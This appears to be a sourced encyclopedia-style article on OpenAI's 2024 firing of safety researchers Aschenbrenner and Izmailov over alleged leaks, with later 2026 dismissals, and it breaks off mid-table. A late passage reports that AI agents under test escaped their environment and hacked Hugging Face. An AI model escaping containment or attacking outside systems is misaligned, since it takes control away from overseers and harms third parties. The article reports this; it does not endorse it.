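# Dismissals of AI company employees over alleged leaking, 2024–2025

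## The OpenAI dismissals and what is publicly known about them

In April 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and, according to a press report, his colleague Pavel Izmailov, both over alleged leaks of internal information. The case drew particular attention because Aschenbrenner worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. He later said that a memo he wrote warning the board about weak security was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

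Leaking is sharing an employer's confidential information with someone not authorised to have it. Retaliation is punishing an employee for raising a concern. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. Someone who sends internal documents to a regulator may break the employer's confidentiality rules and still make a protected disclosure.

### The April 2024 report

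The dismissals became public when The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. The reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation. They identified the researchers as Aschenbrenner, who was on a team dedicated to AI safety, and Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. They wrote that it was not clear what the two had leaked.

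Other outlets soon repeated the story. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, covered it on 12 April for the Canadian news site The Logic and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* and McKay's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking* cited The Information in reporting that the firings followed an internal investigation. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* said both men had leaked "to journalists". This is probably a mistake, because The Information named no recipient in its account of the allegation, and Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's complaint concerned a document he had shared with three outside researchers. All these articles rely on the same report and the same unnamed person, so they do not independently corroborate the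 allegation.

Better evidence about Aschenbrenner came in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had fired him and had told employees the reason was leaking. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile, also gives leaking internal information as the official reason. OpenAI has confirmed his departure in softer words. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both sides therefore agree that he lost his job but disagree about why.

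### The superalignment team

Both men had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to do what people intend. The main technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Aschenbrenner gave Patel the example of a system that writes a million lines of complex code, which no rater could follow.

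OpenAI set out its plan for this problem in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it with large amounts of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems. Before relying on such a system, the researchers would use other AI models to help judge work too difficult for people to judge alone. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner among its contributors.

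In December 2023 the team published its first results, a paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were both co-authors. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, about a month after the firings, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

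Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, listed Aschenbrenner's firing among a series of departures by safety researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Those who left gave different reasons. Kokotajlo said he had resigned after losing confidence in the company, while Sutskever said he was leaving for a project of personal importance and was confident that OpenAI would build safe systems. The cluster of departures suggests strain within OpenAI's safety research, but it cannot explain why the company dismissed any one person.

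### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The firings came five months after a fight over who would run OpenAI. The company had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose board still controlled the business that sold its products. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that the board, which included Sutskever, had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it.

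Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in Altman's removal. The board agreed the next day to rehire Altman. Fortune (2023) dates his formal return to 29 November. In messages to staff, Altman and Bret Taylor named a new initial board of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who had also sat on the old board. Sutskever lost his seat. Altman wrote that he held no ill will towards Sutskever and hoped to keep working with him.

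The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. They also found that the decision had arisen from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman rejoined the board in March. OpenAI also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, about a month before the firings became public. Aschenbrenner dates his security memo to 2023, so the hotline did not yet exist when he took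 his concerns to board members.

### Aschenbrenner and the label "ally of Sutskever"

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. He then worked for the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He joined OpenAI in 2023. Two months after his firing, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the approach of human-level AI, and launched an investment fund of the same name.

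Former colleagues gave Goldman mixed accounts of Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, recalled that Aschenbrenner had taken up a stalled proposal for marking AI-written text and offered to push it through. A current OpenAI researcher said he had been alarmingly willing to antagonise senior people. Several researchers also said that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many specialised AI chips OpenAI owned. Both men deny this through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing.

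The Information's headline described Aschenbrenner as an "ally of Sutskever", and other outlets copied the phrase. The description is understandable, since Sutskever co-led Aschenbrenner's team. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that Sutskever had supported his promotion a few months before the firing and had said something like OpenAI was lucky to have him. As Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted, Aschenbrenner was also one of the very few employees who did not sign the letter for Altman's return.

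Sutskever signed the letter, the most visible test of loyalty that November, and Aschenbrenner did not, which fits poorly with the description of them as allies. Aschenbrenner told Patel that by the Monday he thought the old board's members should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust, but that he objected to the letter because it did not call for an independent board. He said Leike did not sign either. Leike stayed at the company until he resigned six months later.

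Even a close alliance would not prove motive. Managers might have used a minor breach of confidentiality as an excuse to remove Sutskever's supporters, or they might have fired a researcher who happened to work for Sutskever because they believed he had leaked. The label is equally consistent with both explanations. Evidence of motive would have to come from details of the decision, such as who made it, what they discussed, and how they treated other employees who had shared similar documents. OpenAI has published none of these details. Aschenbrenner says a company lawyer asked him about his loyalty and what he had done during the November events. Those questions would be stronger evidence of motive than the label, but only he has described the conversation.

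### Izmailov

Much less is public about Pavel Izmailov. The claims that OpenAI fired him and that it did so over a leak both rest on The Information's unnamed source. Neither Izmailov nor OpenAI is known to have commented publicly on his case.

On his website, Izmailov writes that he previously worked at OpenAI on reasoning and on the alignment of superintelligent AI, and that he contributed to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later in 2024. He is now an assistant professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company. The speaker biography for a 2025 workshop talk, ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025), gives much the same information. Neither mentions a dismissal, but a professional biography would probably omit one even if the report was right.

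The security memo, the document shared with outside researchers and the reprimand from human resources all come from Aschenbrenner's account of his own case, and should not be used to explain Izmailov's. Nothing public connects Izmailov with any of them, or indicates that OpenAI accused the two men of leaking the same thing. The Information named both in one story, and they had worked on the same team, but OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing one and not the other.

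### The rules of employment behind the dispute

Most private-sector jobs in the United States are "at will", meaning the employer may dismiss the employee for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and the employee may also leave for any reason or none. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, presumes this arrangement unless the two sides agree otherwise. Forbidden reasons for dismissal include the employee's race, sex, or protected disclosures.

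OpenAI therefore did not need to prove a leak, let alone a harmful one, before it fired anyone. Aschenbrenner accepted this, telling Patel that the company had "no obligation to keep me on staff" and that an open parting over their disagreements would have made sense. A dismissal can be lawful even if it is harsh or the stated reason is not the real one. To win a retaliation claim in court, an employee has to show that the employer punished him for an act the law protects.

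Technology companies usually have new employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share non-public information and generally still binds them after they leave. These agreements tend to define confidential information broadly, so people can disagree about whether they cover a document that mixes an employee's own ideas with knowledge gained at work. A company may also offer departing employees a separate exit agreement. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed one, and that he refused because he wanted to be free to speak. Whether Izmailov was offered or signed a similar agreement is not public, so his silence is not evidence for either side.

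Before dismissing someone for a leak, a company often runs an internal investigation. Its lawyers or security staff question the employee and search work accounts and files, which the employer normally has the right to inspect. The lawyers represent the company, not the employee, and no independent judge reviews the findings. Aschenbrenner describes such a process, including an interview with a lawyer, conversations with colleagues and a search of his digital records. OpenAI has not released any findings from it. Employers seldom publish findings about ordinary staff, partly to protect privacy, so outsiders have only the two parties' accounts.

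### Timeline

"Asserted by one party" in this table means the claim comes from someone with a stake in the dispute, even if nobody has contradicted it.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team. | Undisputed |
| 2023 | Aschenbrenner sends his security memo to board members and receives a warning from human resources. | Asserted by one party (Aschenbrenner) |
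| About autumn 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the document that he says OpenAI later called the leak. | Asserted by one party (Aschenbrenner) |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman. | Undisputed |
| 29 November 2023 | Altman formally returns; Sutskever is no longer a director. | Undisputed |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI publishes the summary of the WilmerHale review; Altman rejoins the board. | Undisputed |
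| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner. | Undisputed, except for the reason |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Izmailov over an alleged leak. | Reported by unnamed sources (one person) |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team. | Undisputed |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner says that the security memo was a major reason for his firing. | Asserted by one party (Aschenbrenner) |
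| By July 2024 | OpenAI says that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. | Asserted by one party (OpenAI) |
| February 2025 | Meta says that it has fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information. | Asserted by one party (Meta) |

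## Aschenbrenner's account and OpenAI's reply

Most of what is public about why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner comes from about ten minutes of his interview with Patel, released on 4 June 2024. Patel was a sympathetic listener who introduced him as a friend, and Aschenbrenner had reasons to present himself well because the interview also promoted his new essay and investment fund. Still, parts of his account are specific enough to check, and he includes some details that count against him.

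Aschenbrenner described two documents. One was an internal security memo arguing that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft, and he was reprimanded after he sent it to board members. The other was a preparedness document containing ideas that he shared with three outside researchers. By his account, OpenAI called only the preparedness document a leak. Neither document is public.

### The security memo and the HR warning

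Aschenbrenner wrote the security memo in 2023. He told Patel he considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or main algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are the training methods, which would help a rival build its own model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful.

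A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, which he did not describe. It prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources (HR) then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

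By Aschenbrenner's account, he was reprimanded for sending the memo to the board, while the HR representative's remarks were about the memo's contents. OpenAI may have objected to either or both. Patel suggested, in the company's defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. But the board's job was to oversee the company, and Patel found it odd that HR would object to board members receiving such information.

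The remark about racism is hard to judge without the memo. Nothing public indicates that the memo proposed restrictions on Chinese staff. If it had, HR would have had a legal reason to object, since federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people from jobs because of their nationality.

Aschenbrenner accepted some criticism of his manner, telling Patel that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic, could have been more politically savvy, and had probably been annoying at times about security. A former OpenAI employee described him to Goldman as "a bit abrasive".

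### The investigation

In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that, he told Patel, "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The lawyer also asked how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved in it, whether Aschenbrenner and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board events of November 2023.

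OpenAI then spoke to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues and told him he was fired. It had gone through all his digital records from his time at the company, and he said it found the alleged leak during that search.

If OpenAI found the preparedness document only by searching Aschenbrenner's files, something else must have started the investigation. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi called the search a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him. OpenAI may instead have been looking into another suspected leak. The Information reported his dismissal together with Izmailov's, and a general inquiry into leaks could have led to both. Both explanations are possible, but there is no public evidence for either, and Aschenbrenner never said why the lawyer had approached him.

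Only some of the lawyer's questions fit a leak inquiry. A company trying to find out who had talked to journalists might well ask what an employee did during the November events. It is less clear why it would ask for his opinion on government involvement in AGI or about the loyalty of his whole team.

### The grounds he says OpenAI gave

The main ground for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a document he had written on the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. He had written it in a day and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI identified the document when he and others pressed the company to say what he had leaked.

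Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time, and that he had checked the document for sensitive material. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster from the outside version, and a link to internal slides did not work for people outside the company. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He did not think the dates were sensitive, because in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team four years. He added that Altman regularly said such things in public.

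Aschenbrenner's answer covers only the dates, not the words about preparedness, which may have revealed something about OpenAI's internal plans. Even on the dates, a public deadline for solving a research problem is close to a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but not the same. Whether any of this made the document a leak depends on what the company's rules covered.

OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation. At first he remembered discussing the document's ideas with some outside researchers, but not who had received it. He replied that the document was more than six months old and had seemed too unimportant to remember. He had shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email address and had not tried to hide it. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI could easily look up the recipients. Deliberate concealment therefore seems unlikely. But OpenAI has not released a record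 of the interview, so outsiders cannot tell how forthcoming he was.

OpenAI also complained about how Aschenbrenner had engaged on policy. It cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. Aschenbrenner answered that he was discussing this view with many people in the field, and that OpenAI's norms allowed such high-level conversations. As he describes it, this complaint was about his opinions and involved no confidential information.

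Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, described the norms in similar terms that June, while criticising an open letter that asked AI companies to protect whistleblowers. In comments that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the leaders of AI companies had long let their staff warn about AI in public, with "just one red line", which was breaking trust by sharing confidential information. Achiam was defending the companies and not discussing Aschenbrenner's case. If his description is right, the policy conversations were acceptable, and the dispute over the preparedness document depends on whether anything in it was confidential.

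OpenAI's remaining reason for firing Aschenbrenner was the HR warning. He first told Patel that, according to the company, the security memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether this meant sending the memo to the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for it. A few minutes later he said OpenAI had told him he would not have been fired without the memo. When Patel questioned this, Aschenbrenner again said the reason was the warning.

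Aschenbrenner's versions differ slightly, so he cannot have been quoting the company exactly each time. In the most careful one, OpenAI would have given him just a warning for the later conduct if it had not already warned him over the memo. On that account, the memo made the penalty heavier but was not the offence, which leaves open whether it caused the dismissal. He defended the memo by saying that security was a very important issue and that the incident had made him very worried.

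Aschenbrenner also described friction that he did not list among OpenAI's grounds for firing him. He had declined to sign the letter calling for Altman's return and had pressed leaders to keep the company's public commitments. He had also asked whether OpenAI should work with authoritarian governments to build the core infrastructure for AGI. This friction may have influenced the decision to fire him, but he offered no evidence that it did.

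He also said he had discussed the grounds with a few dozen former colleagues, whom he did not name, and that all of them had called the decision "insane". thezvi went further than Aschenbrenner had, writing that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed his description of OpenAI's norms.

### How reports merged the two documents

The confusion began in the interview, when Patel spoke as if OpenAI had treated sending the security memo to the board as part of the leak. Aschenbrenner corrected him and said the leak allegation was only about the document he had shared for feedback.

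Some later reports blurred the distinction again. Transformer described the documents separately, but it opened by reporting that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner he was fired for raising security concerns with the board, which is a simpler and stronger claim than his own. It also attributed the four-year goal to a "Preparedness document" published by OpenAI, although the goal came from the superalignment announcement. thezvi called the preparedness document a memo. Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the security memo the "real reason" for his dismissal, but Aschenbrenner had called it "a major reason".

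SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) went furthest, quoting his description of the preparedness document but writing that OpenAI had more likely fired him because of the security memo. It ended by suggesting, without new evidence, that he had lost his job for raising concerns after a breach. Readers of such accounts could easily conclude that OpenAI had accused him of leaking to its own board, which he did not claim.

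### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment in June. More than a week after the interview, thezvi had seen no response. The company's reply appeared on 4 July, in a New York Times report about a security breach. Other newspapers reprinted the report, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) includes more of OpenAI's statement than The Star's version does.

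The spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns had led to his departure. She said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims, including, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, his account of its security and of the breach in particular. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had handled the breach and told the board about it before he joined the company. The Star's shorter version omits that remark, which is the easiest part of the reply to check because it concerns dates.

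OpenAI's statement does not address most of Aschenbrenner's account. The company did not deny that HR had warned him, that a lawyer had asked about his loyalty, or that someone had told him the warning led to his dismissal. It also did not identify the document he had allegedly leaked. Companies often avoid discussing former employees, so its silence does not confirm his account.

Both sides may be sincere. OpenAI may have had no objection to Aschenbrenner's concerns but still counted the HR warning against him because it thought he had raised them in the wrong way. OpenAI's statement is too short to show whether the company meant this.

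### One security incident or two

According to the Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two unnamed people said executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board.

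The executives did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state, and they did not inform the FBI.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had alluded to this breach on the podcast and had sent his memo to the board after it. The dates make it doubtful that he meant this breach. He said the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already working at OpenAI, but the company says it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

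His likely starting date fits OpenAI's statement. He told Patel that he lost his job just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. The press had reported his dismissal by 12 April 2024, so he probably joined after 12 April 2023. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its July 2023 superalignment announcement. The breach of early 2023 therefore almost certainly happened before he joined.

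According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, the item once linked where Aschenbrenner mentions the incident "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The correction is undated and does not identify the item. If the link led to the Times story, the footnote means that he was not talking about the early 2023 breach. But the interview came out a month before that story, so the link may have led to some other event that was already public, in which case the footnote does not show whether he meant the breach.

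Two incidents are more likely than one, because then both Aschenbrenner's order of events and OpenAI's dates could be right. He may instead have meant the early 2023 breach and misremembered the order, perhaps because he heard about it only after writing the memo. But the board already knew about that breach, so he would have had less reason to alert its members. No other source is known to have described a second incident.

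If there were two incidents, OpenAI replied about the wrong one and did not answer his claim. If there was only one, he was mistaken about the event he says made him go to the board, which would make the rest of his account somewhat less reliable.

### Dates and corroboration

Aschenbrenner gave few exact dates, but he told Patel that an earnings call by the chipmaker Nvidia had taken place exactly a year earlier. That call was on 24 May 2023, so they probably recorded the interview in late May 2024. He said that the lawyer had questioned him "a bit over a month ago". This must be a loose estimate, since the press had reported his dismissal at least six weeks before the recording.

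| Event | Probable date | Support beyond Aschenbrenner's word |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies internal discussions at OpenAI. | Early 2023 | Two unnamed people in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser; OpenAI acknowledges the incident |
| Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI. | Mid-April to early July 2023 | OpenAI's July 2023 announcement lists him |
| He writes the security memo and shows it to colleagues and leaders. | 2023, after joining | The Times confirms that he wrote a memo, but not whom he first showed it to |
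| A major security incident occurs. | A few weeks after the memo | None, unless he meant the early 2023 breach |
| He sends the memo to board members. | Soon after the incident | The Times reports this as fact; OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns |
| The board presses the leadership about security. | Within days | None |
| He receives the HR warning. | Soon afterwards | None; OpenAI's July 2024 statement does not mention it |
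| He shares the preparedness document. | About September 2023 | None; OpenAI has not publicly identified the alleged leak |
| He receives a promotion. | A few months before April 2024 | None |
| A lawyer questions him, and OpenAI searches his files. | By early April 2024 | Press reports of an internal investigation, but none of the questions |
| OpenAI fires him for alleged leaking. | By 12 April 2024 | The Information's unnamed source; OpenAI confirms that he left |
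| OpenAI tells him that the HR warning turned a warning into a dismissal. | At the dismissal | None; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure |

Aschenbrenner did not say whether he shared the preparedness document before or after the HR warning. If the warning came first, OpenAI could argue that he should have been especially careful about its rules. If it came afterward, it could not have influenced his decision to share the document and would be a weaker reason for a heavier penalty.

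### Evidence since 2024

Later testimony supports the general argument of Aschenbrenner's security memo, though it does not show why OpenAI fired him. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A foreign government could exploit such weaknesses by recruiting an employee or taking over an employee's account.

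OpenAI rejected the wider criticism. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. By July 2024 it had set up a safety and security committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. These steps do not show how good its security was when Aschenbrenner wrote the memo.

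In 2025 Goldman interviewed more than a dozen people, including investors and Aschenbrenner's friends and former colleagues, but Aschenbrenner declined to comment. Her profile contains little new about the dismissal. Some former colleagues suspected he had begun preparing his essay and fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched both so soon after leaving. Aschenbrenner did not list this among the company's grounds for dismissing him, and the timing is weak evidence for it.

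Several people involved in the November 2023 events testified in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early funder, accused Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. His lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

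None of this testimony is known to concern Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Doubts about Altman's honesty would also bear on it only indirectly, since Aschenbrenner did not say that Altman had made the decision. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict was about those claims, so it does not support OpenAI's reasons for the firing either.

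OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in autumn 2026 is a closer comparison. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate a security incident.

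Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The 2026 dismissals suggest that OpenAI is willing to fire people for sharing information with outside researchers, which makes it more plausible that the company sincerely regarded the preparedness document as a serious breach. However, some of the information shared in 2026 reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which seems more sensitive than a planning date, and the company may have tightened its rules since 2024. The 2026 dismissals are also a second case in which OpenAI fired safety researchers without publishing enough detail for outsiders to judge the accusation.

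## When sharing a document counts as a leak

Aschenbrenner admits that he gave the preparedness document to three people outside OpenAI but disputes that this was a leak. Even if it was, OpenAI was not necessarily right to fire him, because a leak can be too minor or too innocent to justify dismissal.

### Four premises

An employer that dismisses someone for leaking relies on four premises:

- The content was confidential.
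- The recipient had no authorisation to receive it.
- The employee knew the rule or should have known it.
- The employer applied the same rule to other employees.

Whether sharing a document counts as a leak depends on what it contains and who receives it. Emailing a published blog post to a rival company is not a leak because the post is already public, and sending secret designs to the company's own outside lawyers is not one because the company trusts them with the designs. Authorisation can also be partial. An outside auditor may have permission to see only some records, or to see them on the company's systems but not in private messages.

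What the employee knew affects how much blame he deserves. A rule can guide only people who can find out what it requires before they act. Under a "should have known" standard, an employee can't escape blame by never reading the policy. That standard depends on the employer having had a policy that a careful reader could apply.

Equal treatment matters partly because people learn rules by watching what their colleagues do. If managers know that dozens of employees share similar documents and never object, employees can reasonably conclude that the practice is allowed. If the company then dismisses one of them for it, the sharing alone does not explain why it chose that person. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a recent change of policy, or the leak allegation may be a pretext.

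Labour arbitrators in the United States ask similar questions when a union contract allows dismissal only for "just cause". In the 1960s, the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out seven well-known tests, including whether the employee had fair warning and whether the employer enforced the rule evenly. At-will employees have no such protection, so the four premises can show whether their dismissal is fair but not whether it is lawful.

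### The employer's objection

An employer can reply that sharing a document is a leak whenever the content is confidential and the recipient is unauthorised. A rival that learns a secret training method can use it whether or not the employee knew the rule. Ignorance is also easy to claim and hard to disprove, so a company that accepts it as an excuse may encourage carelessness. Companies catch only some of the people who leak, and equal treatment arguably shouldn't make a leak harder to punish because earlier ones went undetected.

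This reply is convincing for the most serious leaks, because employees know without a written policy that they may not copy model weights for a competitor. It is much less convincing for borderline content, where employees can learn what is allowed only from the policy or from what colleagues do. The point about undetected leaks is fair, but it does not excuse an employer that knew about similar conduct and ignored it.

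### What the preparedness document contained

The reference to a future computing cluster, which Aschenbrenner removed from the outside copy, could have shown a rival how much computing power OpenAI expected to have. The dead link to internal slides could still have revealed a title. But by his account, OpenAI objected only to the line about AGI by 2027–2028 and timelines for preparedness.

OpenAI was answering the man who wrote the document, so it had little reason to withhold a better example. Unless Aschenbrenner left something out of his account, the planning line was probably the most sensitive passage the company could find.

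The dates in that line were close to what OpenAI had already made public. Its announcement gave the superalignment team a four-year deadline, which fell in mid-2027, and said that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. An outsider could easily have guessed from this that OpenAI was preparing for AGI in about 2027 or soon after.

Aschenbrenner's other evidence that the dates were public is weaker. He told Patel he thought Leike had mentioned the planning horizon on a podcast a couple of weeks earlier, which would have been around May 2024. Aschenbrenner had shared the document about eight months before that, so the podcast cannot show that the horizon was public when he shared it.

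### OpenAI's best case

An internal planning assumption can be more sensitive than a public goal with the same date. Companies announce ambitious goals partly to attract recruits and investors, so outsiders discount them. A planning assumption shows what managers believe strongly enough to spend money on. A drug company might announce that it hopes to have a treatment in four years, but a competitor would learn much more from a schedule showing that the company had already booked factory space. Similarly, a rival that knew OpenAI was actually planning for AGI by 2027–2028 could infer how fast OpenAI expected its models to improve.

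The words about preparedness may have been more sensitive than the dates. If Aschenbrenner was describing OpenAI's own planning, he told outsiders that the company expected AGI within about five years and had no dated plan to prepare for it. He was somewhat more likely giving only his opinion on how to plan, since he called the text a brainstorming document containing his own ideas, but the exact wording is not public. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks from its models, in late October 2023, probably a few weeks after he shared the document. Even general remarks about preparedness could therefore have touched on unannounced plans.

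An author is a poor judge of his own redactions. He looks for passages he already considers sensitive, and after months inside a company he may forget which facts outsiders don't know. He also cannot know what a rival has learned elsewhere and could combine with a detail that looks harmless. Aschenbrenner checked the document himself and did not say that anyone else had. thezvi wrote that Aschenbrenner had redacted the actual confidential information before sharing it, but that relies on Aschenbrenner's judgement.

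These are good reasons for a company to require a second person to check documents before they go out, but they do not show that OpenAI required this in 2023.

### Whether the document justified dismissal

Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. He did not claim that anyone at the company had approved his three readers. A common practice can amount to permission, but only for the kind of material usually shared, so a practice of sharing research ideas would not have covered company plans. Whether the readers were authorised therefore depends largely on whether the disputed line was his own idea or a fact about OpenAI. It would also help to know whether the readers had signed confidentiality agreements, which he did not mention.

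His care in editing the document shows that he knew some internal facts had to stay inside the company, but not that he should have recognised the planning line as one of them. OpenAI could support the second claim by publishing its autumn 2023 policy, or training material that listed planning dates as confidential, but it has released neither.

There is even less public evidence that the company treated employees equally. It has not identified anyone else it disciplined for sharing a similar document before April 2024. Izmailov's case does not show equal treatment, because Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* says it was unclear what he or Aschenbrenner had leaked. But only Aschenbrenner's word supports the claim that people shared such documents all the time.

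Sharing the preparedness document may therefore have been a leak in the narrow sense, if one line revealed an internal assumption to people who were not permitted to know it. On the public evidence, it was a weak reason to fire someone. OpenAI may even have agreed, since Aschenbrenner says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not already had one.

### The October 2026 dismissals

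The same problem arose two and a half years later, when OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then allowed METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine its internal records of the hack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

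The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) explains that the newspaper later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources. A company spokesperson said the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". That wording also covers an employee who reads something without permission but never leaks it.

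Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committees and advisers responsible for safety at OpenAI. They defended their conduct and asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators. Each also posted an account on X. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak said a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out of the building.

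| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
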